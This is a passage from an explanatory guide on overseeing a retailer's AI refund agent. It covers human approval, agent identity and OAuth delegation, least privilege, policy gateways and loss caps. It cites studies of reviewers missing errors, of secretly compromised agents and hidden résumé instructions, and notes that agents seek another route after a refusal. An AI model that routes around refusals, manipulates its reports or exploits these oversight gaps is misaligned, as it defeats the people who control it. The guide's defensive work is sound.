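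Experiments give a better idea of the error rate. Yan asked another group to approve or reject each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They allowed 40 percent of those seven. Excluding a harmless call to an airport, which nearly everyone allowed, the figure is 32 percent, for actions such as reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that pace, one person could approve all of the retailer's 1,000 writes in a little over two hours, and the log would show a human approval for every one.

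More information helps, according to Hossain and colleagues. Each of their 80 volunteers judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% |
| The user's original rule and a full log | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% |

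Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The further gain from organising them is less certain, because each group had 20 people and the difference could be due to chance. If two of the retailer's 30 daily requests should be refused, there would be 40 such requests in twenty working days. At these rates, a reviewer would approve 22 of them with a short description and about 10 with the best display.

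Reviewers are worst at catching errors that cause no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed silent errors while feeling highly confident. A better display doesn't always fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

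Judging an agent's action is even harder if the agent's own account of it is false. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked on realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, and only 8.6 percent noticed. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's advice about whom to hire. Expertise alone doesn't protect people, since specialists were more easily fooled than others in some scenarios.

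None of these people were professional refund reviewers, and they had no money of their own at stake. A trained employee might do better. But at least a third of the requests in the approval experiments were bad. Bad requests are rarer at a real company, and reviewers' attention fades faster when they approve nearly everything. Until the retailer has tested its own reviewers with planted requests, it would be unwise to assume they catch more than about two thirds of the errors.

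### What an approval request must contain

A button marked "Allow refund?" tells the reviewer almost nothing. Hossain and colleagues propose that a request should repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link each claim to evidence. For a $900 refund on a dining table, the request might look like this:

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
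| Rule | A person must approve every refund above $500 |
| Exact action | Refund $900 to the card that paid for the order |
| Consequence | The customer gets the full price back and keeps the table |
| Evidence | Links to the customer's message and the payment. No photo. The warehouse has not received a return |
| Undoing it | Staff can cancel until the payment leaves; after that, the customer would have to repay it |
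| Choices | Approve, refuse, or pass to a member of staff |

The refund amount and card shown in the approval request must come from the payments tool, because a mistaken or manipulated agent may describe the refund wrongly. The approval should cover only those values, so that an agent that changes $900 to $1,900 has to ask again. The request should also list missing evidence, because a reviewer who reads "No photo" can ask for one, but might not notice that a tidy summary left it out.

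A refusal has to cover other ways to get the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. If a reviewer refuses the $900, the agent shouldn't be able to offer the customer $450 twice. An approval request should also never ask for a password. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent could collect people's credentials through the Model Context Protocol's method of asking them for input.

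The reviewer needs two minutes to review each action, access to the linked records, and a manager who doesn't complain about refusals. If staff have an hourly target for closed tickets and each refusal creates more work, they have a good reason to approve everything.

### How far to rely on approval

Many of the companies that advised NIST on agent security want people to approve consequential actions. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) lists ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta among those that would match human oversight to the risk. Docusign gives the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. Docusign has a commercial interest in checkpoints because it sells software for signing and managing agreements, but few companies would want an agent to commit them to $1 million without approval.

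Fisher and Galluzzo warn that relying too heavily on human approval brings "a severe risk of consent fatigue". They are mostly discussing agents that keep asking for access to new data and tools in the middle of a task, while the companies' advice is about a few expensive decisions. The retailer can follow both by settling the agent's access in advance and requiring approval only for the 30 flagged writes. Fisher and Galluzzo also mention pre-approved "flight plans" for agents as a way to reduce requests.

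A company should treat approval as a safeguard that lets some errors through, and put a hard limit behind it. For example, the payments tool should block a $6,000 refund for a $60 lamp even if a reviewer approves it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that long use of automation wears away the skills an overseer needs. The experiments support the first claim fairly well. They don't show that approval is useless, since people in the Hossain experiment refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests even with the weakest display.

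*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users faced than on their ability to correct them. This is another reason to work on the agent's limits before working on the approval screen.

In its response to NIST, the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2026) asked the agency to turn "human-in-the-loop" into "specific, testable practices" for coding agents, with accountable roles and defined approval gates. The retailer could do this for refunds by naming its reviewers and recording what share of planted bad requests they refuse. A policy that only requires a human to review large refunds sets no standard for how well they do it, so passing an audit on it means little.

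### When to widen or narrow an agent's freedom

After a month without a refusal, someone will propose raising the $500 threshold. They may be right, since approvals that never change anything waste time and get people used to approving without reading. But the lack of refusals may also mean that reviewers have become less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A participant in preliminary interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

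Besides the approvals, the owner therefore has to check whether the reviewers refused the planted requests, whether they opened the evidence and took long enough to read it, and whether later complaints and reversed payments confirmed their decisions. The record must also come from the current model, instructions and tools, because approvals of last month's version are weak evidence about this month's.

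Staff must also review enough cases. If they check a month's 80 large refunds and find no mistakes, the agent could still have an error rate of 3.7 percent, because an agent with that rate would get 80 in a row right about one time in twenty. At four large refunds a day, it would make a mistake roughly every seven working days. To rule out an error rate above 1 percent with the same confidence, the retailer would need about 300 correct refunds in a row, or 75 working days of refunds.

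If the evidence is good, the owner can let the agent do more without approval, one kind of action at a time. Refunds between $500 and $600 might move from "ask first" to "act and notify", with extra sampling for the first month and a new entry in the register. If the reviewers failed the planted tests, their approvals are very weak evidence about the agent, and the threshold should stay where it is. The owner could improve the request, give reviewers more time, or replace their judgement with a hard limit, such as no refund above $500 until the warehouse has the item.

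Reviewers shouldn't be able to give the agent more freedom by accident. Some coding agents let a user approve actions for a whole session or longer instead of one at a time. A tired reviewer at the retailer could turn off the $500 rule with one click on a similar "always allow" button, so the retailer should remove that button from every "ask first" action.

Any shift supervisor should be able to move an action to "ask first" immediately, but moving it back should require the business owner's agreement. A serious wrong payment or a sudden rise in complaints is enough reason to make the agent ask first, even before anyone knows the cause. When the model version, instructions or a tool changes, actions that recently stopped needing approval should also return to "ask first" until the retailer has repeated its tests.

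## Giving an agent its own identity and delegated authority

The $500 rule works only if the payments tool can identify requests from the refund agent. If the agent logs in as a supervisor who may refund any amount, the tool will apply the supervisor's permissions, and the agent can refund $900 without approval. The identity an agent uses therefore affects which rules a service can enforce and what an investigator can learn afterwards.

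### Four ways to connect an agent

| How the agent connects | What the service's log shows | Whose permissions apply | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an employee's password or open session | The employee | The employee's, in full | Change the password and end all the employee's sessions, which also interrupts the employee |
| With a shared service account | The account, but not which program or person used it | The account's, often wide enough for every program that shares it | Change the account's key, which stops every program that shares it |
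| With its own identity alone | The agent | The agent's | Disable the agent's identity |
| With its own identity, on behalf of an employee | Both | What the token grants, ideally no more than both of them may do | End the agent's authority to act for that employee, or disable its identity for everyone |

An agent that uses an employee's password or session is impersonating that employee. NIST calls this "a common pattern" and advises against it. It can happen even if nobody shares a password, because an agent that an employee runs on a work computer under their own account may be able to use whatever the employee is already logged in to. If the agent then issues a bad refund, the employee can deny responsibility, and the log can't show which of them issued it. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked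 NIST for "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution".

Giving an agent a shared service account is a common shortcut because the account already exists. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical company that rushes to launch a purchasing agent and gives it an old account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority and suppliers' bank details that it changed during a data "fix". At the retailer, a program that exports payments for the accountants might use the same account as the refund agent. Changing the account's key to stop the agent would also stop the export, and a supervisor who knows this may hesitate to do it.

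An agent that acts only under its own identity is easy to recognise and switch off. This suits most of the retailer's tickets, which come straight from customers. It works less well when an employee makes the request. Suppose Priya, a new employee, may refund up to $100. She asks the agent to refund $400, and the payments tool allows it because the agent's own limit is $500. Priya has used the agent to do something she isn't allowed to do herself, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem.

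If the agent acts on Priya's behalf under its own identity (delegation), the payments tool can check both identities and refuse the $400 refund. Delegation is the better choice for any refund an employee requests. The retailer shouldn't extend it to customers' own tickets by listing the head of customer service as the requester, because the log would then show her delegating refunds she had never heard of.

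### A token exchange, step by step

OAuth has a standard way to set up delegation, published in 2020 as RFC 8693 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program trades one token for another. Say a customer phones Priya about a broken lamp, and she opens a ticket and asks the agent to refund $60:

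1. Priya has logged in through the company's identity provider. The support software passes the agent's software a token that identifies her, called the subject token.
2. The agent's software obtains a token that identifies the agent, called the actor token.
3. It sends both to an authorization server, the program that issues access tokens. The request also gives the service it wants to use (the payments tool) and the scope it wants (refunds).
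4. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and unexpired, then decides whether this agent may act for Priya. Her token can include a field, "may_act", that names who may do so. Otherwise the server needs a rule from the company, for example that the refund agent may act for anyone in customer support.
5. The server returns a new token, along with its type and usually its lifetime. If the new token grants a different scope from the one requested, the reply has to include the actual scope.
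6. The agent's software sends the refund call with the new token. The payments tool checks the token, pays the $60 and records both names.

The language model doesn't need to see any of these tokens. It only requests the refund, and the surrounding software handles the tokens, so a hidden instruction in a ticket can't make the model reveal them.

Using a separate token for each of the three tools on each ticket would require at most 1,500 token exchanges in the agent's eight-hour day, or about three a minute, which is a light load for a server.

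Leaving out the signature and a few technical fields, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "retailer-authorization-server",
  "sub": "priya",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud": "payments-tool",
  "scope": "refunds",
  "exp": 1796133900
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The issuer. The payments tool uses it to find the right key for checking the signature |
| sub | The subject, the person whose authority the agent is using |
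| act | The actor, the party making the request now |
| aud | The audience, the service that should accept the token. Others should reject it |
| scope | The kinds of access the token grants |
| exp | The expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:05 UTC on 1 December 2026 |

The server signs the token, so if anyone changes "priya" to a supervisor's name, the signature no longer matches and the payments tool rejects the token.

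A vendor that advertises "token exchange" may not offer delegation, because the standard also supports impersonation and makes the actor token optional. Without an actor token, the server can issue a token that names Priya and has no "act" field, and the payments tool can't distinguish it from one that Priya uses herself. The retailer should ask to see a sample token. It should then make a test refund and check that the log shows both names, because a tool can receive both and record only one.

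The standard also doesn't specify how to combine Priya's permissions with the agent's. The company that runs the authorization server decides that, and the safe rule is to grant only the permissions that both have. The scope "refunds" doesn't include an amount, so either the payments tool has to look up Priya's $100 limit or the token has to carry it in an additional field.

The standard also doesn't define a field for an approver. If Priya requests a $900 refund and a reviewer approves it, three parties are involved, but the token has fields only for Priya and the agent. Booth and colleagues ask how to connect an agent's identity with the person who approves its action, so NIST evidently doesn't regard this as settled. For now, the retailer can store the approval separately and link it to the refund. It shouldn't issue the token in the reviewer's name, because the reviewer approved the refund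 but didn't request it.

### Finished and unfinished standards

Token exchange assumes that the agent can prove its identity, that someone has set up its accounts, and that the payments tool trusts the server that issued the token. Other standards cover each of these.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a running program an identity without a stored password or key. A companion system, SPIRE, checks facts about the program, such as which machine it is on and which software package it came from. It then issues a short-lived cryptographic document that the program can present to other services. This document could serve as the agent's credential in the exchange. But SPIRE does not check the standing instructions that the program sends to the model, so the refund agent might receive the same identity even after someone rewrote its instructions.

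SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems. When the refund agent reaches the end date in its register entry, the retailer could use SCIM to remove the agent's accounts from all three tools at once, if the vendors all support this. Booth and colleagues point out that SCIM provides neither authentication (proof of who is asking) nor authorisation (permission to act). The core standard defines records for users and groups, so a vendor has to add its own way to mark an account as an agent's.

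WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is IETF work on carrying a program's identity from one service to the next, even when the services run on different platforms. It builds on ideas like those in SPIFFE. It would matter to the retailer if a refund passed through several internal programs before reaching the payments tool.

In the Priya example, the payments vendor probably runs its own authorization server and has no reason to accept a token from the retailer's. But it may already trust the retailer's identity provider for staff logins. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses that trust. The agent's software exchanges proof of Priya's login for a signed statement from the identity provider, then presents the statement to the vendor's server, which issues the access token.

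This arrangement, also known as Cross-App Access, lets the company decide centrally which applications may connect. At Vercel, by contrast, an employee apparently gave an outside product "Allow All" permissions. Cross-App Access would have helped only if Vercel had also blocked employees from granting such access themselves.

| Standard | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | A token that can name both the employee and the agent | Published by the IETF in 2020 |
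| SPIFFE | Proof of which program is asking | Published and in use, maintained outside the IETF |
| SCIM | Creation and removal of accounts across systems | Published by the IETF in 2015, for users and groups |
| WIMSE | A program's identity across several services and platforms | "Emerging", according to NIST in August 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Access to another company's service through a shared login system | IETF draft, version 04 in May 2026 |

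RFC 8693 is a finished document, even though its status is "Proposed Standard". Many widely used internet standards never move beyond that label. Drafts can be useful too, and the Model Context Protocol follows a draft version of OAuth, 2.1, according to Booth and colleagues. The practical risk with a draft is that two vendors implement different versions and their products don't work together. A contract should therefore give the draft's version number and require the vendor to move to the final standard within a set time.

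Existing products may not fully support this. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, told NIST that people and agent systems expect finer-grained control than current identity systems can provide. The retailer may well find that its ticketing tool can record an agent and an employee together, while its payments tool supports only an API key. In that case, it should at least give the agent its own key and record the employee's name in the ticket.

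### NIST's identity project

NIST is planning a project that would show how to put these pieces together. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on use cases, identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection. The retailer has to answer some of their questions anyway: whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, how an agent proves its authority to perform a specific action, and whether the user is allowed to see the combined answer when an agent draws on several data sources.

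A permanent identity with temporary tokens is probably best for the refund agent. The identity should be permanent because the register entry, the owner and the off switch are all tied to it. The token that lets the agent refund a lamp can expire when the ticket closes.

The project covers agents inside an enterprise, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The candidate use cases are staff productivity, security work and software development. Customer service isn't among them, although the refund agent fits the kind of system the paper describes. The first phase excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a customer's own shopping agent that writes to demand a refund. The retailer may not be able to tell that agent's messages from a person's. NIST acknowledges in its August post that this problem is harder, particularly if the customer has given the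 agent their password. Work on tying an agent's credentials to a consumer's identity is at an early stage. The retailer can reasonably treat a shopping agent's message like any other customer ticket and rely on its own checks before paying.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference talk in November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST intends to build example systems from commercially available products and publish a practice guide. It has said it will release material in stages, and the blog posts are part of that.

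The August post, *Back to the Future*, warns against sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. It says many of these problems are old ones in identity management, though agents also create some new ones. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The refund agent would usually be tied to a system, since no employee operates it for most of its work. The post also warns that running agents on employees' own computers makes a central register hard to keep. If agents must run there, NIST wants companies to confine them, for example in a sandbox.

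On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Harold Booth and three NIST colleagues, as the follow-up post it had promised on principles for durable agent design. It covers the systems that issue and manage agents' identities, so it is aimed more at the people who build or choose those systems than at an agent's business owner. Because the blog post has no version number and NIST can edit it at any time, a buyer who wants a vendor to follow the tenets should copy their wording into the contract with the date.

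In September, NIST (2026) also released final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines apply to agents' tokens as well as people's.

### When one agent asks another

Priya's token is fairly simple because only one agent stands between her and the payment. Suppose instead that Priya, whose limit is still $100, asks a general assistant, agent A, to settle a complaint about a $400 chair. A passes the request to the refund agent, B, which passes the payment to C, an agent that the payments vendor has embedded in its tool.

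If each agent uses only its own identity, Priya's limit is lost at the first step, because A's request to B doesn't include her identity. B compares the $400 with its own $500 limit and accepts the request. C receives a valid token from B and pays. The payments log shows B, and every agent has stayed within its own permissions, but none of them checked Priya's.

Repeating the token exchange at each step can help an investigator reconstruct the route. The token that B presents to C can still have Priya as its subject, with B as the current actor and A listed inside the "act" field as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues specify that a service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. If the retailer had forbidden assistant A to arrange refunds, C would still pay the refund, even though the token lists A.

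The limits therefore have to stay in the parts of the token that services check. An authorization server can narrow the permissions at each exchange, but the standard doesn't require it to. If the server that issues B's token applies the $100 limit but the server that issues C's token grants plain "refunds", the limit is lost again.

Some limits never get into a token. For example, Priya might tell the assistant to refund the chair only once the warehouse has it back. That condition is sent as ordinary text, which A may shorten when it writes to B, so C may receive only a request to refund $400.

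Transaction tokens, another IETF effort, are meant to preserve the original request. When a request enters a company's systems, a service issues a short-lived signed token that records who made the request, what it is for, and details such as an order number or an amount. Every program that handles the request receives this information and can check that nobody has altered it. In Priya's case, the token could record the order and a maximum of $100, and B would have no authority to raise that maximum. NIST describes the aim as making sure that authority shrinks as one party passes it to the next.

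This works best inside one company. The tokens are meant for a single trust domain, a group of systems that accept the same authority, but agent C belongs to the payments vendor. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes how to carry identity and permissions across such a boundary, but it was still a draft in June, at version 14. There is also no agreed way to record the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications don't represent delegated actors consistently across different kinds of token or classify actors by type. A service might read "refund-agent" in a token and have no standard way to determine whether it is an AI agent or an ordinary program. McGuinness's proposal is an individual draft from April, an even earlier stage.

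Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for more than one person within a single task. If three employees each ask for some of a batch of forty refunds, a token with one subject can't identify all three. The simplest remedy is to split the batch into three, one for each employee. Authority is also hard to withdraw partway along a delegation chain. If the retailer suspends Priya while C is working, C's token may remain valid until it expires, and the vendor may not learn of the suspension.

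*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) concludes from problems like these that OAuth and similar standards are "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of interacting agents, and proposes a decentralised alternative. NIST wants to build on the existing standards, and has the better case for one agent and three tools, since an ordinary OAuth token can already name Priya and the refund agent. The criticism is stronger for long chains across companies. Even there, the unfinished drafts all extend OAuth, which suggests that the people working on the problem consider it incomplete but worth extending. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, likewise separates the resources available today from long-term questions about highly autonomous agents, and includes delegated authority among the long-term questions.

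The login-software company WorkOS advises anyone whose design depends on deep chains of agents to "expect to pioneer". The retailer can avoid such a chain by letting the refund agent call the payments tool's ordinary refund function and leaving C switched off. It can also have B's software reject any request from another agent that arrives without a token for the employee behind the request. B shouldn't accept a message saying "Priya approved this" in place of the token, because A could write that even if it were false.

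### The difference between identity and authority

Even a perfect token would not have kept the $60 from going to the wrong Martin. It would have correctly identified the employee and the agent, but neither had authority to pay that person.

Several readers made this objection in comments on NIST's August post. One wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies argued that a system should carry out each consequential action only after establishing authority for it. Another reader added that an agent can change tools or pass on its work after receiving permission, so each authorisation may be valid even though the agent has drifted from what the person wanted.

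The Box Commons, a trade association in formation, argues in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that an agent's identity is incomplete without a certificate of safe behaviour, and that agents should have to hold one before they act in sensitive settings. A certificate could help a buyer choose between agents, but it wouldn't show that a particular refund was owed to the person receiving it. A new model version or an edit to the instructions could also make the certificate out of date within a day.

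The objection is correct, but it isn't a reason to give identity less attention. A rule such as "refund only the customer on the ticket, and no more than the employee may refund" can be enforced only if each request identifies the agent and the employee it is acting for. If the agent uses Priya's password, the payments tool can't even apply the $500 limit. Identity makes it possible to check each action, but the company still has to build the check.

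The vendor SpruceID recommends that agents carry signed credentials listing what they may do. That would make an agent's permissions easier to inspect, but a list that includes "refunds" has the same weakness as a scope. Checking each call as the agent makes it is more useful. NIST mentions a specification called AuthZEN, which gives services a common way to have a separate policy system decide whether to allow a request. In the lamp example, that system could compare the order number, customer and amount with the ticket and the original payment, and refuse the request if any didn't match. This also addresses much of the concern about drift, because the system makes a new decision for each action instead of relying on one from the start of the task.

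Such a check works only if the facts it compares identify the right customer. Martin's ticket had no order number, so a rule that matched only surname and product would have approved a refund to either customer. The retailer should set the policy system to reject any refund without an order number. If $60 still goes to the wrong person, the token will at least show that an employee asked for the refund and the agent chose whom to pay.

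## Limiting what an agent can reach and change

A policy check can block a refund to the wrong customer, but the retailer needs no check for actions the agent has no permission to take. Least privilege means granting only the access a task needs. Companies often abandon least privilege gradually. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems read-only. The job later grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, so the team grants more write access than it intended and moves on.

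### From the task to the permissions

The refund agent's register entry already lists what it may do. For each action, the technical owner can find the narrowest permission the product offers, grant that one and remove the rest. With three typical products, the result might look like this:

| System | What the task needs | Narrowest permission on offer | What that permission still allows | What the owner removes |
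|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Read the record of the customer on the ticket | Read customer records | Reading every customer's record | Editing, deleting, bulk export |
| Ticketing tool | Read, answer and close refund tickets | Read and update tickets in the refund queue | Answering or closing any ticket in that queue | Other queues, messages to new addresses, user settings |
| Payments tool | Read a payment and its earlier refunds, and refund it | Read payments, create refunds | Refunding any payment in full | New charges, payouts to bank accounts, account settings |

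An unused permission is a risk because the agent could later use it by mistake, for example to change a customer's address that appears wrong. Without the edit permission, the agent can't change the address, whatever the model outputs.

The technical owner then has to test that forbidden actions fail. The test should use the agent's real credentials but send the calls directly, without the model. If a tester asks the agent to change an address and it declines, the model may have declined on its own, so the test doesn't show whether the permission would block the change. AWS's *Policy integration*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, tests the policy directly with a short script that requests a $750 refund the policy should deny.

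| Test call | What should refuse it |
|---|---|
| Change a customer's address | The customer database's own permissions |
| Export all customer records | The customer database's own permissions |
| Send a message to an address that isn't on the ticket | The ticketing tool's own permissions |
| Pay money out to a new bank account | The payments tool's own permissions |
| Open the record of a customer who has no ticket | A check that the retailer adds |
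| Refund $501 without approval | A check that the retailer adds |
| Refund a payment that belongs to another ticket | A check that the retailer adds |
| Make a 41st refund within an hour | A cap that the retailer adds |

After each call, the tester should check the record itself, because a tool can return an error and still make the change. If only the products' own permissions were in place, the last four calls would succeed.

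### The overlap rule

An agent that works for an employee can easily end up with more access than either of them should have for the job. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, separates the rights an agent has of its own from those it uses on someone's behalf. As a request passes from one agent to another, the scope must never exceed what the person who delegated it may do. The task sets a further limit. The agent should therefore hold at most the overlap of all three:

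user's rights ∩ agent's own rights ∩ task's needs

The symbol ∩ means "only what both sides include". Suppose the retailer has 40,000 customers, and Priya asks the agent to refund $60 for one customer's lamp:

| | Accounts it covers | Largest refund |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's rights | All 40,000 | $100 |
| The agent's own rights | Those with an open refund ticket | $500 |
| The task's needs | The one on this ticket | $60 |
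| Overlap | The one on this ticket | $60 |

For amounts, the overlap is the smallest figure, so Priya's $100 limit would still block her $400 refund for the chair.

The other two limits are just as necessary. If the retailer ignores the agent's own rights, a supervisor's request gives the agent a supervisor's powers. An instruction hidden in the ticket could also lead the agent to open other customers' accounts, which Priya is allowed to see, if the retailer doesn't limit access to what the task needs. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that may call a tool with broader permissions than the human user has, even though the model behaves exactly as instructed.

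The retailer's software should work out what the task needs from records the agent can't change, such as the customer number on the ticket and the price on the original payment. If the model supplied this information, a mistaken or manipulated model could widen its own access. Most refund tickets come straight from customers, so no employee's rights apply, and the main limit on the agent is what the task needs.

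### What SaaS permissions leave out

Vendors usually design permissions around job roles. A support employee might need any customer's record at some point, so the "read customer records" permission covers every record. Replacing an API key with OAuth doesn't necessarily narrow access, because the new token may have an equally broad scope. NIST observes that broad, role-based access persists even in organisations that have moved to modern systems.

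A typical scope, like the one in Priya's token, also sets no limit on the amount or the recipient. People have supplied these limits through training and common sense, so a product can work well for years without having them built in.

Permissions also apply to one product at a time, while an agent can use several together. The retailer's customer database contains a customer's home address, a ticket mentions that she is away until the 20th, and the payments tool shows that she has just bought a $4,000 television. Together, these fairly ordinary facts would be useful to a burglar. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a similar example of a support agent that combines a customer database, a knowledge base and email in unanticipated ways and sends sensitive records outside the company. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and NIST has not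 yet answered. The retailer can reduce the risk by hiding fields the agent doesn't need and by letting it send messages only to the customer on the ticket.

The customer may have even less control over an embedded agent. NHIMG's *Why do SaaS-based AI agents create more risk* points out that such an agent can reach whatever its role can reach, regardless of how the vendor labels the feature. Before enabling one, the retailer should find out which role it uses and whether an administrator can assign a narrower one.

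### Checking the details of each action

Rich Authorization Requests, a published extension of OAuth, let a program ask for something more specific than a scope. For the lamp, the agent's software could send the authorization server a request like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "payment": "pay-48213",
  "max_amount": "60.00",
  "currency": "USD"
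}]
```

If the server approves the request, it issues a token that can be used only for a payment with those details. However, the standard doesn't define the fields of a refund request. The payments vendor has to choose them and build its tool to enforce them, so the retailer can't adopt this alone.

Under AuthZEN, the payments tool sends a request to a separate policy system before it acts. The request identifies who wants to act, what they want to do, which record it concerns, and the circumstances. For example, the tool might check whether the refund agent, acting for Priya, may refund $60 on a certain payment for a certain ticket. The retailer can keep its rules for all three tools in one place if the vendors support the specification. The retailer must also decide what happens when the policy system is down. Refunds should wait, because otherwise an attacker could remove the limit by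 causing an outage.

A gateway is the most practical choice when vendors support neither, because the retailer can run it without their help. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes one that intercepts and evaluates every action sent through it, outside the agent's own code. A hidden instruction can't change the gateway's rules, even if it changes the actions the model requests.

The rules themselves can be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only of "$500 or less". The rule meant to enforce this allows only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Testing $450 and $750, the amounts in AWS's sample calls, would not reveal the error. The retailer should test $499.99, $500 and $500.01. AWS also offers software that converts rules staff write in plain English, and the retailer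 should be just as careful with those.

A gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. If the agent's software also holds a key to the payments tool, it can bypass the gateway. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that the gateway accept the agent's credentials and pass only narrow ones on to the next service, so the agent never holds a payments token. The Coalition and Microsoft also recommend that the tool at the end of the chain check each request again, which limits the damage if someone misconfigures the gateway.

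### Capping the loss

A rule on single refunds doesn't limit how many the agent makes. The refund agent normally makes 25 refunds an hour. Suppose the retailer caps it at 40 an hour and at $500 for each refund without approval. The most it can pay out wrongly is then:

40 refunds × $500 = $20,000 for each hour of undetected misuse

This bound holds whether the cause is a faulty model, a hidden instruction or a mistake in the standing instructions, so the owner can present it to executives without predicting how the agent will fail. It is still far above normal spending, which is $1,500 for 25 refunds of $60. A second cap of $5,000 an hour on total value would reduce the maximum loss by three quarters, though the retailer would first have to compare it with its own busy hours. The maximum loss depends as much on how quickly someone notices the failure as on the cap. If nobody notices until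 the end of an eight-hour day, the first two limits alone would allow a loss of $160,000.

The bound is easy to break by accident:

- If the count restarts on the hour, the agent can make 40 refunds at 9:59 and 40 more at 10:00, for a loss of $40,000 in two minutes. The cap should cover any 60 minutes in a row.
- If the retailer runs five copies of the agent and each has its own count, the bound is $100,000 an hour. All copies need to share one count.
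- If the agent can change its own settings, or reach the payments tool by another route, there is no bound.

A cap on refunds will sometimes block legitimate ones. If refunds arrive at random around an average of 25 an hour, about one hour in 500 would exceed a cap of 40. This would happen much more often in the week after a holiday. Refunds over the cap should wait for a person to review them, and a supervisor should be able to raise the cap for a day.

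The same approach works for data, which the $20,000 figure does not include. At 500 tickets a day, the agent opens about 63 customer records an hour. If the customer database returned no more than 100 records an hour, anyone misusing the agent's access would need more than two weeks of continuous copying to get all 40,000, whereas a bulk export permission might let them do it in minutes.

### Protecting the token

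Someone who steals a payments token can bypass a gateway's caps by calling the payments tool directly. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

To address this problem, the token guidance that NIST released with CISA in September, Interagency Report 8587, calls for access tokens that are valid for no more than an hour and for services to reject them after that, according to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026). The refund agent handles a ticket in about a minute, so a five-minute lifetime would probably be enough. A short lifetime helps less if the thief also has the refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a program uses to get new access tokens. The retailer should ask its vendors about both kinds of token.

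Every token must also name its audience, and services must reject any token that doesn't. A thief who steals the agent's ticketing token can't use it to make refunds, provided the payments tool checks the audience. The report also forbids writing tokens to logs. This mistake is easy to make with agents because developers often log every message an agent sends to find out why it did something odd.

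The guidance is voluntary and mainly for federal agencies and their cloud providers, though Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, quotes one of the guidance's authors recommending it to anyone who uses tokens to manage access. Providers are responsible for issuing tokens securely and offering security settings, and customers are responsible for using those settings and reviewing permissions. The guidance covers signed tokens, and API keys are outside its main scope, so it is less useful to a retailer whose payments tool accepts only an API key. The wider risks of agents' access are also outside its main scope, and NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines for them.

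Proof of possession makes a stolen token much less useful. In the version NIST recommends, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one secret. It sends the other, public key when it requests a token, and the server ties the token to that key. For every call, the software uses the secret key to sign a short statement of the time and the address it is calling. The payments tool checks that the signature matches the key named in the token, and someone who copied only the token can't produce that signature.

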